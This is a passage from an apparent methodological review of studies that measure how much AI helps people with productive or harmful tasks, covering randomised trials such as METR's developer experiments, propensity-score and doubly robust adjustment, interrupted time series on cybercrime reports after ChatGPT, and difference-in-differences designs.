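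The effect is small, and the two groups dropped out at different rates. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because participants who fully complied earned $80 in the two-week group and less than $6 in the one-day group. If lonelier people were more likely to quit the two-week group, or less lonely people were more likely to quit the one-day group, dropout alone could create a gap of this size. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to adjust for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting can only correct for characteristics they recorded.

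Of the two-week participants who finished, 19% broke the ban at some point. The researchers blocked 36 AI sites in Chrome with a browser extension and could see ChatGPT messages from any device, but they relied on self-reports for other assistants used on a phone. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study excluded anyone who valued it more than that, and the effect on those people could be quite different.

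### Developers who would not work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the original trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task, rather than for each developer. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, which made a comparison possible with only 16 people.

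Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Surveys often ask users how much time AI has saved them, and this result suggests that the answers can have the wrong sign.

METR's estimated slowdown of 19% depends partly on the method of averaging. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, notes that the same data can be summarised as a 24% increase in developers' total hours. The 19% figure averages proportional changes across tasks, while the 24% figure compares total hours, which gives long tasks more weight. Suppose AI leaves a one-hour task unchanged and lengthens a ten-hour task to twelve hours. The average proportional increase is about 10%, but total hours rise by 18%. The re-analysis also applied a stricter correction for the small number of developers,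 and its interval for the slowdown, −0.2% to +41.6%, just includes zero. A slowdown is still the most likely reading, but its size is uncertain.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that its results were unreliable. The raw estimates had moved towards a speed-up:

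| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear that they would be assigned to the no-AI condition, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common, though METR attributes most of the increase to higher expectations of AI.

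The lottery couldn't correct for this, because the developers chose which tasks to submit before the draw. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 60% on the other three, an average of 25%. If developers hold back two of the three tasks with large savings, the average over the remaining eight is about 16%. The trial would then correctly estimate the saving on the tasks it included but underestimate the saving across all the developers' work. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's re-analysis, gives some support to this account. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the type they were most tempted to withhold.

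Task time had also become harder to measure, because developers using AI agents often started another job while the agent worked and struggled to say how long each had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the data provide only weak evidence of how much more.

Fixing the task in advance prevents people from withholding tasks they care about, and letting everyone use some AI removes the main reason for refusing to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that did both. Participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached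 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This estimate covers one task and measures uplift over an older model. The pilot did not measure how either group would have done without AI, which is the baseline that some safety policies use.

### Changing models, leaky controls and uneven skill

In July and August 2025, practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about several problems, including METR's trouble finding people to work without AI. Another was that AI models can change during a study. One practitioner noticed that nominally the same model began refusing many more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. The comparison remains valid if an update reaches all participants at once, although the trial then measures the effect of a changing product. Updates that reach some participants earlier than others can bias the result. During the eight-week laboratory trial,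 OpenAI released GPT-5 after six weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. Participants received both, so the result can't be attributed to any single model.

Control groups may also use AI anyway, which practitioners call contamination. If the people who use AI gain the same amount whichever group they are in, the measured gap shrinks in proportion:

Measured gap = effect of use × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

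If AI adds 20 points and 90% of the AI group use it, but so do 30% of the controls, the measured gap is 20 × 0.6 = 12 points. Analysts who know both shares can reverse the calculation by using random assignment as an instrument, but participants who broke the rules don't always admit it. Some researchers therefore let them confess at the end without penalty. One practitioner expected more cheating than in drug trials, where patients given the placebo usually can't get the drug. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and network their control group used, and in the exit survey only four of the 76 controls admitted occasional use. That level of control is feasible in a supervised laboratory but not in an office or over months of ordinary life.

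Spillover differs from contamination in that controls benefit from AI without using it, for instance when a colleague passes on a method learned from a chatbot. Blocking AI websites does not prevent spillover, but keeping the groups in separate rooms or sessions helps.

The laboratory trial also shows how quickly baselines shift. To keep its internet group free of AI, the researchers had to block the AI summaries in search results, so the group used a kind of web search that many people no longer have. A comparison with search as it existed in 2025 might have found an even smaller uplift. Researchers have to choose between these two baselines, because a single control group can't provide both.

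Skill with AI varies between users and grows over time. One practitioner expected complete beginners to gain little from a model but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Hong's participants all had four hours of training, but some barely used the models while others used 1.4 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. A trial therefore estimates what its participants could do with the AI at the time, whereas a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people will be able to do after a few years of practice. A trial could overestimate or underestimate what real attackers can do with AI, since some are already practised users and others have never tried it.

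Participants also know whether they have AI, because a chatbot has no placebo. People who expect it to help may try harder or check its answers less carefully. Finished trials may also go unpublished. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews, for commercial or security reasons.

### Attempts and harm

In a trial, researchers recruit and pay a fixed number of participants and tell them to attempt the task, so the results cannot show how many people would attempt it on their own, or how often. Of the factors that determine total harm, a trial usually provides evidence only about the chance of success. To draw any conclusion about the total, an analyst has to combine the trial's results with population data on attempts.

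AI could change the number of attempts even if it doesn't change how often they succeed. During the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. The developers in METR's trial also overestimated how much AI was helping them. If would-be criminals overestimate AI's help too, some who would otherwise never have tried might make an attempt. More failed attempts could still do damage, though they might also give police more chances to catch people.

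Trials can miss gains in scale for the same reason. In the romance experiment, both partners had the same number of volunteers, and the researchers counted how many agreed to a request. But an AI agent can hold far more conversations at once than a person, and Gressel and colleagues heard of small pilots in which one operator used AI to keep several victims talking at the same time.

Success in a trial may not lead to harm in the world. Hong's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, whereas someone acting alone would have to find both without attracting attention. No one carried out the plans in the Amazon study, so the specialists' scores are predictions. In the romance experiment, an ethics board approved the deception on the condition that volunteers learned the truth at the end. The researchers could not ask for money, so they asked volunteers to install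 a harmless app instead. Many people who would install a free app for a new friend would presumably refuse to send their savings.

Researchers can't ask criminals to commit crimes under observation, so they recruit students and other volunteers, whose motives and tolerance for risk differ from those of real offenders. Researchers also have to choose only one route to an attack. A practitioner warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule it out on others.

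## Comparing users with similar non-users

The obvious way to use deployment data is to compare people who chose to use AI with similar non-users. In a few cases, researchers have checked such a comparison against a randomised trial of the same intervention, with mixed results.

### How adjustment works

Suppose that in the earlier example, where 65% of users and 40% of non-users succeeded, the two groups differ only in experience. Three quarters of the users are experienced, compared with one quarter of the non-users. Without AI, experienced people succeed 70% of the time and novices 30%. An analyst who knows everyone's experience can measure these two rates among the non-users, then weight them by the share of experienced people and novices among the users. This gives the success rate users would have had without AI: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. Subtracting it from 65% gives the true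 effect on users, 5 percentage points.

The calculation relies on two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same measured characteristics, users and non-users would have done equally well without the AI. Overlap means that for every kind of user there are some non-users of the same kind. If every experienced person used AI, the data would not show how experienced people do without it. Analysts can check overlap in the data, but not unconfoundedness, because they can't observe how users would have done without the AI. If the experienced people who chose AI were also more motivated and would have succeeded 75% of the time without it, the true effect would be only about 1 point, but the calculation would still give 5.

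Matching pairs each user with the most similar non-users, but real records contain dozens of characteristics, and few people match on all of them. The more characteristics there are, the less similar the nearest match tends to be. The propensity score reduces the problem to one number, the estimated chance that someone with given characteristics uses the tool. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if adjusting for all the characteristics is enough to remove the bias, adjusting for this score is enough too. For example, if 225 of 400 experienced people use AI, their score is 56%. If 75 of 600 novices do, their score is 12.5%.

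Analysts can also use the score to reweight the non-users. Each non-user gets a weight of score ÷ (1 − score), which is 1.29 for experienced people and 0.14 for novices. The 175 experienced non-users then count as 225 people and the 525 novices as 75, which matches the mix among users. Their weighted success rate is 60%.

A doubly robust estimator combines these weights with a model that predicts how each person would do without AI. Suppose the model ignores experience and predicts 40% for everyone, which would put the effect at 25 points. The analyst checks the model against the non-users and finds its predictions are 30 points too low for experienced people and 10 points too high for novices. With the weights applied, the predictions are too low by 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 10 = 20 points, so the corrected effect is 25 − 20 = 5 points. If the model had been right, its errors would have averaged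 zero even with bad weights. The estimate is therefore right if either the model or the weights are right. Estimators of this kind cannot correct for characteristics that nobody recorded.

### Microsoft's two releases of one feature

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, tested these methods on a Windows feature that Microsoft released in two ways. Owners could turn the feature on in their settings, and 4.5% of a sample of 445,286 devices had it on in the first half of December 2022. During the same two weeks, Microsoft switched it on for a random 2.6% of a sample of 435,170 devices whose owners had not chosen it. Both samples include the same performance measures and the same details of hardware and use, so the researchers could estimate the effect from the owners who opted in and compare it with the experimental result. To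 release the data publicly, Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature does or what the outcomes measure.

Owners who opted in were heavier users. Their devices were in use over 40% longer than the others, and 69% of them counted as highly engaged, compared with 45% of the rest. On a general measure of device performance, the raw gap between devices with and without the feature was almost six times the benchmark effect, but adjustment removed the excess:

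| Estimated effect on general performance | All devices | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who opted in, raw gap | 1.21 | 0.55 |
| Owners who opted in, doubly robust | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Experiment, raw gap | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Experiment, doubly robust (the benchmark) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Trimming means dropping devices whose estimated chance of having the feature is so extreme that they have few counterparts in the other group. It removed 32% of the devices that could opt in, and nearly all of the removed devices lacked the feature, so the trimmed estimates describe only the devices that remain. Predictive models that performed better generally gave estimates closer to the benchmark, and the worst models' estimates were no closer than the raw gap. A random forest (a common machine-learning method) with default settings gave an estimate of −55 because its propensity scores produced very unstable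 weights. An analyst without an experiment could have avoided this by testing each model's predictions on data it had not seen.

An imbalance between the randomised groups weakens the benchmark. Young and Dillon judged the groups well balanced by a common rule of thumb, but 49.5% of the devices that received the feature were highly engaged, compared with 44.9% of the controls. That gap is about ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Adjustment should barely change the result of a sound experiment, but here it halved the effect, from 0.43 to 0.21. The benchmark therefore depends on adjusting for the same characteristics as the estimate it is meant to check, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the estimate.

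Adjustment failed for the outcome that the feature was designed to change. The data on owners who opted in showed a 54% decline in the probability of the outcome, while the experiment showed 43%. All five methods that the researchers tried gave estimates far from the experimental result and barely different from the raw comparison. Young and Dillon suspect that an unrecorded factor influenced both the decision to opt in and the outcome. The characteristics that Microsoft's product team normally uses in its analyses explained about 13% of the variation in general performance but almost none of the variation in the targeted outcome, so adjusting for them changed little.

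Another possible explanation is that the feature had a larger effect on devices whose owners wanted it. Without the feature, 98.6% of devices in both samples had the targeted outcome. With it, the share was 60.1% where Microsoft had switched the feature on and 45.4% where owners had chosen it. If a lower starting point explained the whole discrepancy, fewer than 90% of the devices whose owners opted in would have had the outcome without the feature, which is possible but far from the 98.6% seen elsewhere. If the feature instead had a larger effect on these devices, 54% would be roughly right for people who chose it, and the experiment, which excluded them, would have measured a different quantity. Under either explanation, it would be a mistake to apply the 54% to everyone else.

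### Why the sensitivity test passed

Analysts who can't test unconfoundedness often calculate how strong an unrecorded characteristic would have to be to bring their estimate down to zero. For the targeted outcome, it would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the decision to opt in, which is implausible. For general performance, 1.3% would have been enough, and an unrecorded characteristic as influential as total device usage could easily have pushed the estimate past zero. Yet only the general performance estimate, the less robust of the two by this test, matched the experiment.

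The test correctly indicated that the feature had a large effect, since 54% and 43% are both far from zero. But it wasn't designed to check the size of the effect, which matters if, say, a company's policy requires new safeguards once uplift exceeds 50%. Young and Dillon recommend testing against values that would change a decision, as well as zero, and checking how well the recorded characteristics predict the outcome. The check on prediction would have helped more here. When the researchers simulated a hidden characteristic as influential as device usage, the targeted estimate moved by only about 1 point, so even a test against 50% would probably have been reassuring.

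### Job training and advertising

Microsoft's adopters and non-adopters were at least similar enough to compare, unlike the groups in the first well-known test of this kind. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) used an American programme that had assigned job training by lottery to former addicts, former offenders and others with very poor job prospects. He kept the trainees, replaced the randomised control group with people from two national surveys, and applied the adjustment methods economists used at the time.

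According to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024), the estimated gain in yearly earnings from the experiment was about $851 for women and $886 for men. The adjusted estimates varied widely by method, and many showed large losses. Men in the two surveys had earned an average of $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees, so the regressions had to extrapolate from the earnings of settled workers to those of men who had barely worked.

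In 1999 the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensity scores to discard survey members who did not resemble the trainees, and their estimate for men came close to the experimental result. Cutting a comparison group of 15,922 to the best 185 matches for 185 trainees raises the standard error by only about 40%, because the small number of trainees already limits precision.

Imbens and Xu found that modern methods largely agree with one another on these data once analysts have ensured overlap. They also used 1975 earnings as a negative-control outcome, since training that began after 1975 couldn't have affected them. The adjusted comparisons generally did find an effect, which suggests that the groups still differed in ways the data did not capture and that the match with the experiment was partly luck. Young and Dillon's re-analysis suggests the same. With one survey, their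 four estimates ranged from about $1,100 to $2,400, compared with $1,761 in the experiment. With the other, three estimates were roughly $1,000 and the fourth was a loss of about $1,300. Without the experiment, an analyst would have had trouble telling which survey to trust.

Richer data don't necessarily solve the problem. Gordon and colleagues compared randomised advertising experiments at Facebook with adjusted comparisons of people who had and had not seen the same adverts. The adjusted estimates often missed the experimental results, even with extensive information on users' characteristics and behaviour. This is partly because Facebook's systems show adverts to people who are predicted to respond, so those who see an advert are already more likely to be interested in the product.

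### Who chose Copilot at NAV IT

Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, analysed two years of code from 25 developers who used the AI coding assistant and 14 who did not. The study took place at NAV IT, the technology division of Norway's welfare administration, where 100 developers volunteered to use Copilot in September 2023.

| Average lines of code added per week | Copilot users | Non-users |
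|---|---|---|
| Year before Copilot | about 188 | about 80 |
| Year after | about 200 | about 70 |

In the second year, the users added nearly three times as much code as the non-users, but they had already added more than twice as much before Copilot arrived, and their own output did not change significantly afterwards. A manager who saw only the second year might have credited Copilot with the gap. The adopters at the American retailer had also been ahead beforehand, though by much less.

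Adjustment could not have achieved much with 14 non-users, since few if any resembled the most active adopters. The sample also excluded developers who did not share their GitHub usernames and those who averaged fewer than one code submission a week.

The interviews suggest that the two groups also differed in what they stood to gain. One developer saw little use for Copilot because his team had already designed away much of the repetitive code that it writes well. Another had watched an unconvincing demonstration and didn't think Copilot was worth his time. If people decline a tool partly because it would help them less, adjusting for past output accounts for adopters having already produced more, but doesn't show how much non-adopters would gain. An estimate from NAV IT's volunteers would probably overstate the benefit of giving Copilot to everyone.

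### When AI use is a guess

Microsoft knew which devices had the feature, but researchers often have to infer AI use from the text people produce. In *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) did this for social scientists and psychologists. They started with 65 words and word stems associated with chatbots, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and kept those whose frequency had at least tripled between 2022 and 2024. They counted an author as a user if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–24 than in 2021–22. They matched the resulting 8,120 users to 24,360 apparent non-users with similar publication records, fields and career lengths.

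The users' output rose by 15% relative to the non-users in 2023 and by 36% in 2024. The average impact factor of the journals they published in rose slightly too, by 1.3% and 2.0%.

Some apparent non-users will have used AI without leaving these traces, especially for coding or data analysis, and some apparent users will have written words like "delve" without AI. If these errors are unrelated to how much people publish, they shrink the estimate, just as control participants who secretly use AI shrink the measured effect in a trial.

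If AI raises output by 30%, but only 70% of the apparent users really use it and 20% of the apparent non-users do too, the measured gap shrinks to 30 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 15%. Filimonovic and colleagues label about 10% of authors as users, but the studies they cite estimate AI use at anywhere from 13.5% of biomedical abstracts to 35% of papers in some collections. Those studies count papers, not authors, but their estimates suggest that the non-user group contains many real users.

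The errors may well depend on output, which would push the estimate the other way. Suppose that 5% of abstracts contain one of the words, whoever writes them, and that none of an author's earlier abstracts did. An author with one paper in 2023–24 then has a 5% chance of counting as a user, while an author with six has a 26% chance. Prolific authors would be overrepresented among users, so users would appear to publish more than non-users after 2022 even if AI had no effect. Matching on output in 2021 and 2022 does not prevent this, because the labels depend on papers published later. Filimonovic and colleagues tried different word lists and stricter cut-offs, and their results held. But each check inferred AI use from the same papers that it counted as output, so it could not rule this problem out.

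A study of misuse could easily make the same mistake. If investigators label scammers as AI users when any of their messages looks machine-written, the scammers who send the most messages will be the most likely to get the label. AI will then seem to make scammers more productive even if it doesn't.

### When the system randomises its own output

Adjustment is sound by construction in one case, when the system randomizes its own output. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different replies. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) show how to use this randomness. For each interaction, the provider logs at least one reply that the system could have shown but didn't, along with how likely that reply was compared with the one it showed.

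One of their examples is a lending site where an AI drafts two pitches for each potential lender and sends one at random. An analyst wants to know whether concrete pitches do better than vague ones. The AI tailors its drafts, so lenders who like concrete pitches tend to get two of them. With some invented numbers:

| The two drafts | Lenders | Approval if the concrete pitch is sent | Approval if the vague pitch is sent |
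|---|---|---|---|
| Both concrete | 400 | 60% | – |
| One of each | 200 | 40% | 35% |
| Both vague | 400 | – | 20% |

Comparing everyone who received a concrete pitch with everyone who received a vague one gives 56% against 23%. Most of this 33-point gap arises because the AI sent different pitches to different kinds of lender. Among the 200 lenders with one draft of each kind, chance alone decided which pitch they saw, so the 5-point difference is a causal effect. The analyst doesn't need to know anything else about these lenders, because even an unrecorded trait can't influence a random draw. Lenders with two drafts of the same kind are excluded because they provide no comparison.

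If one draft was more likely than the other, the analyst weights each outcome by the inverse of the probability of the draft sent. Some language model providers report these probabilities. When they don't, the analyst can estimate them by running the same request many times and counting how often each kind of reply appears, as long as the model version, prompt and settings match the original interaction.

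The 5 points are the effect of sending a concrete pitch as this AI writes it. If its concrete pitches also tell more stories or rely more on guilt than its other pitches, the estimate includes the effects of those features too. A company deciding whether to steer its system towards concrete pitches needs this combined effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of concreteness. The estimate applies only to lenders who could have received either kind of pitch.

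Athey and colleagues suggest a similar design for comparing two models. Both models answer each request, the system sends one answer at random, and the user rates it. This measures how much value the newer model's replies add over the older model's. A provider could apply the same logic to estimate the value of answering borderline requests that its model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. However, a refused user can ask again or try another company's model, and the provider would still have to find out what happened outside the chat.

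None of this identifies the effect of using the system rather than not using it, because every logged alternative is another AI reply. To estimate uplift over a search engine, an analyst still needs outcomes for people who did not use the AI, and some reason to believe they are comparable to those who did.

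## Before-and-after comparisons and difference-in-differences around a model's release

Nobody used ChatGPT before OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, so before-and-after studies use outcomes from before that date as the comparison group. This avoids comparing people who chose AI with people who declined it, but the studies still have to separate the effect of the release from everything else that changed over the same months.

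### Interrupted time series

If an outcome was already rising, subtracting its average before the release from its average afterwards would credit the AI with growth that was coming anyway. An interrupted time series fits a line to the earlier period, extends it past the release, and measures how far the later data depart from it:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × Timeₜ + β₂ × Afterₜ + β₃ × Sinceₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the outcome in week t, such as the number of scam reports, and εₜ is random variation. Timeₜ counts weeks from the start of the data. Afterₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. Sinceₜ counts the weeks since the release and is 0 before it. The coefficients are the starting level (β₀), the trend before the release (β₁), the jump at the release (β₂) and the change in trend afterwards (β₃). The counterfactual is the pre-release trend line extended past the release, β₀ + β₁ × Timeₜ, so the estimated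 effect k weeks after the release is β₂ + β₃ × k.

### Cybercrime reports after ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, fitted this model to reports from two websites. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses that have attacked or probed servers, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. The AbuseIPDB data began in January 2022 and the Chainabuse data in January 2021, and both ended in October 2023.

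| Weekly reports | Malicious addresses (AbuseIPDB) | Crypto scams (Chainabuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Trend before the release, per week (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change of trend afterwards, per week (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

The release came 48 weeks into the AbuseIPDB data. Extending the pre-release trend to that week gives 3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110, or about 4.6 million reports a week. The jump is 24% of that level, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 35%. For crypto scams, the projected level is about 950 reports a week, and the jump is 76% of that level.

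To check these results, Luu and Samuel re-estimated both models with a method that allows for correlation between neighbouring weeks, which can make an ordinary regression understate the uncertainty. In the crypto model they also controlled for the price of Bitcoin, because a rising price may attract both criminals and inexperienced buyers. The jump in malicious addresses stayed at 1.12 million, with a wider interval of 0.5 to 1.7 million. The jump in crypto scams fell slightly to 700 reports, with an interval of 58 to 1,342. Both jumps remained statistically significant, but the faster growth in crypto scams after the release did not (p = 0.26).

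The jumps are therefore unlikely to be ordinary week-to-week noise, and the study is stronger for finding a jump in two separate sources. Neither check tests whether ChatGPT caused the jumps, and Luu and Samuel advise caution about causality.

### Other explanations for the jumps

The timing fits an AI effect poorly. People took up ChatGPT over months, and criminals needed time to work out how to use it, so its effect should have started small and grown. Instead, the estimated effect on malicious addresses started large and shrank. The later decline of 16,670 reports a week, which Luu and Samuel call trivial beside the initial jump, adds up to about 800,000 reports over 48 weeks. By late October 2023, after OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4, the estimated effect was only about 6% of the projected level.

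Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more alert to AI scams and that defences improved. But the change in trend is not statistically significant, so the jump may have lasted. A 24% rise at the moment of release is hard to reconcile with a study co-led by the University of Strathclyde. The university reports that the study analysed 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums and found criminals struggling to adopt AI.

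The regression also does not establish that the reports jumped on 30 November, because the researchers fixed the break at that date. If reports had actually surged in October 2022 or January 2023, β₂ would absorb much of the surge. A simple test is to repeat the analysis with false release dates. If a false date in June 2022 produced a jump of similar size, the jump at the real date would be weaker evidence of an effect. Luu and Samuel do not report such a test.

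Changes in how people report crime could also have produced the jumps. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new users could raise the count without any increase in attacks. AbuseIPDB publishes only the latest 30 days of data, and Luu and Samuel rebuilt the earlier data from copies in a web archive. Their series starts in January 2022, so it has no December from before the release to compare with the one after, and a seasonal rise would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

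The way people filed the crypto reports probably changed during the study's baseline period. TRM Labs, which runs Chainabuse, announced the site's public opening on 18 May 2022, with "hundreds of reports" available (*TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool*, 2022). Yet the study's series begins 16 months earlier, and its coefficients imply about 49,000 reports before the opening. Most of the early records must have come from somewhere else, or from people who reported old scams later. One possible source is Bitcoinabuse.com, an older site. One day after the study's data end, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had bought that site and merged its reports into Chainabuse. A new site also tends to attract more reports as more people hear of it.

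ChatGPT's release also came 19 days after FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. FTX customers lost access to their money, which made them targets for fake recovery services, and the publicity may have prompted other victims to report old losses. Controlling for the price of Bitcoin would not remove these effects. The bankruptcy is unlikely to explain the rise in malicious addresses, but the two series may have risen for different reasons.

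An interrupted time series attributes any departure from the old trend to the release. Luu and Samuel note that a control series, which the AI should not affect, would help rule out other explanations, but they did not include one.

### Adding a comparison group

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the group that the AI affects and subtracts the change in a group that it does not. Suppose police want to know whether a new chatbot has increased romance scams, which depend on long written conversations. They compare these with card skimming, in which thieves fit a device to a cash machine to copy people's cards. A chatbot is little help with that. With invented numbers:

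| Complaints per week | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scams | 1,000 | 1,400 | +400 |
| Card skimming | 500 | 650 | +150 |
| Difference | 500 | 750 | +250 |

Romance-scam complaints rose by 400 a week after the chatbot's release, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole rise to the chatbot. But skimming complaints also rose by 150 a week, perhaps because a publicity campaign encouraged victims of every crime to come forward. Subtracting that rise gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 250 extra romance-scam complaints a week.

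Romance scams were twice as common as skimming to begin with, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the calculation uses only changes. Using only changes also helps when people who adopt AI already differed from those who didn't. The Copilot users at NAV IT, for example, were well ahead of their colleagues before the tool arrived. Difference-in-differences shrinks the second-year gap from about 130 lines of code a week to about 22, and with so few developers, even that could be chance.

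The estimate equals the true effect only under the parallel-trends assumption, which holds that without the AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. When the assumption fails, the error is the difference between the two trends:

Difference-in-differences = effect on the affected group + (its change without the AI − the comparison group's change)

In the example, we assume that romance-scam complaints would have risen by 150, to 1,150, without the chatbot. If they would have risen by 300 anyway, the true effect is 100.

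The estimate also depends on whether the analyst assumes parallel trends in numbers or in percentages. Skimming complaints rose by 30%. If romance-scam complaints would also have risen by 30% without the chatbot, they would have reached 1,300, and the chatbot would have added 100 complaints instead of 250. The two assumptions cannot both hold when the groups start at different levels and the comparison group changes. Parallel percentages are more plausible if the publicity campaign raised the share of victims who complain, but the analyst has to argue for one assumption or the other.

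The AI must also have no effect on the comparison group. If the chatbot led some thieves to switch from skimming to romance scams, this spillover would reduce skimming complaints and make the estimate too high.

### Checking the trends before the release

Analysts can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the release, but not how they would have moved afterward without the AI. Suppose the weekly gap between romance-scam and skimming complaints was 400 two years before the last pre-release count, 450 one year before it, and 500 at that count. The gap was already widening by 50 a year, so some of the 250 increase after the release would probably have appeared anyway.

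A flat gap between the groups before the release would be reassuring but not conclusive, because groups that have moved together for years can still separate if another event coincides with the release. Noisy data also make this check easier to pass, since noise can hide a real difference in trends.

The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed replacing this pass-or-fail check with a range of estimates. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes one version, which assumes that the departure from parallel trends after the release is at most M̄ times the largest departure before it. In the example, the largest yearly departure was 50 complaints, so with M̄ = 1 the effect in the first year lies between 200 and 300. The range reaches zero only at M̄ = 5, so the groups would have to diverge at least five times as fast as they ever had before to account for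 the whole estimate. The range widens in later years because departures can accumulate.

The other common version starts by extending the earlier trend in a straight line, which would put the effect in the example at 200. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes this as the case M = 0. Larger values of M let the line bend. In real studies, both versions also allow for sampling error, so noisy pre-release data widen the range.

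The estimates in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, are fragile. The estimated effect on the number of daily comments is statistically significant only if departures from parallel trends after treatment are at most 0.30 times as large as the largest one before it (M̄ = 0.30). For the number of people commenting each day, the limit is 0.50.

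These ranges can mislead too. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a case in which the first version reported a positive effect as robust, even to departures from parallel trends larger than the whole visible trend before treatment. The analysis had pooled groups with different histories, which hid the ones whose trends were already diverging. Without those groups, the effect was close to zero. The worst earlier departure may also have come from an event that won't recur, such as the pandemic. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets analysts give some earlier periods more weight than others, but they must justify the weights.

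### When everyone gets the AI at once

A public release often leaves no one without access. Studies of gradual rollouts can compare people who received a tool at different dates, but ChatGPT became available in most countries on the same day. Analysts therefore compare groups that the AI could affect a great deal with groups that it could affect only slightly. In its simplest form, the model is:

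Outcome = group's usual level + period's usual level + β × (exposure × after release) + random variation

Exposure ranges from 0 for a group the AI cannot affect to 1 for a fully exposed group. β is the extra change in a fully exposed group compared with an unexposed one.

Difference-in-differences measures the difference in effects between groups, so it misses any effect they share. Suppose ChatGPT raises grades by 0.05 points in every university course by tutoring students, and by another 0.07 in courses without supervised exams by letting students hand in work they did not do. Comparing courses with and without supervised exams would give an estimate of 0.07, while the total effect in courses without them is 0.12.

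Exposure that varies by degree also requires a stronger form of parallel trends. More and less exposed groups must have been going to follow the same trend without AI, and the less exposed groups must have been going to follow the same trend as the highly exposed groups if they had been equally exposed. That assumption is doubtful if professors who set essays are also more relaxed about outside help than those who set exams.

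### University grades and take-home work

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, applied this design to 1,391 courses at a public university in the American Midwest. They measured each course's exposure, which they call susceptibility, as the share of the final grade that came from unsupervised work, such as essays and problem sets. A language model extracted these shares from syllabuses, and its figures differed from human readers' by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

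The researchers used each course's 2019 syllabus throughout to measure its exposure. Current syllabuses would have mixed instructors' responses to ChatGPT into that measure, because a course whose professor replaced essays with exams because of ChatGPT would have moved into the less exposed group. They also avoided 2022 syllabuses, because many courses had moved their assessments online during the pandemic and had not fully moved back.

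The pandemic caused a larger problem for the estimate. Grades in more susceptible courses fell relative to the others early in the pandemic and recovered by 2022, so there was no settled period immediately before ChatGPT. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore calculated the effect under two extreme assumptions:

| Assumption about the pandemic's effect | Extra rise in grades in a fully susceptible course | Standard error |
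|---|---|---|
| It had vanished by 2023 | 0.010 points | 0.045 |
| It persisted in full after 2022 | 0.071 points | 0.024 |

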